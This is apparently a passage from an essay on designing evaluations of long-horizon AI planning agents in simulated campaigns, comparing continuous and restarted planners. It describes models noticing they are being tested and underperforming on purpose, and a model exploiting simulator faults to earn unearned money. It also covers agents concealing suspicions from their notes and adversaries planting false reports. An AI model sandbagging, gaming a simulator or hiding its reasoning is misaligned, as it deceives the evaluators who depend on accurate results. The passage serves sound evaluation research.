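A model might notice that the company isn't real and behave differently. OpenAI expects this even of models in its lowest tier for loss of control, which can recognise an evaluation if prompted and may subtly underperform when told to. A model could also look for faults in the simulator, as GPT-5.6 Sol did in METR's tests, and use them to give the company money it hadn't earned.

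If an agent recognizes the simulation, that could also distort the comparison between continuous and restarted planners. A continuous agent sees all 24 months and has time to notice that customers repeat the same phrases. A restarted agent sees one month at a time and may not record its suspicions in its notes. If the continuous agent stopped trying as a result, the restarted one would look better than it is. Evaluators can search the agents' reasoning and notes for signs of suspicion and compare results across simulations of different quality. A harmless task helps a little, because a model has less reason to hide skill at selling software than skill at evading the police.

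Realistic opponents are harder to supply. A simulated competitor that follows fixed rules is predictable, so an agent can learn to beat it without much strategy. Real targets investigate, share warnings and change their defences. Hugging Face, for example, shut its attackers out within days. benwr's definition requires an agent to compete with people who are also planning, and OpenAI's highest tier for loss of control likewise specifies "active countermeasures". A test campaign without countermeasures may overstate what any planner could achieve.

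It may also favour the relay. An intelligent opponent could plant a false report and wait for one burst to copy it into the notes as fact, or could learn when restarts happen and act just before them. A continuous planner that remembered where the report came from might be quicker to distrust it. Evaluators could use other AI models or people as opponents, but either would make the runs more expensive and the outcomes more variable. The cheapest simulated campaign would therefore be least reliable for testing how a relay and a continuous planner handle an intelligent opponent, which may be one of the biggest differences between them.
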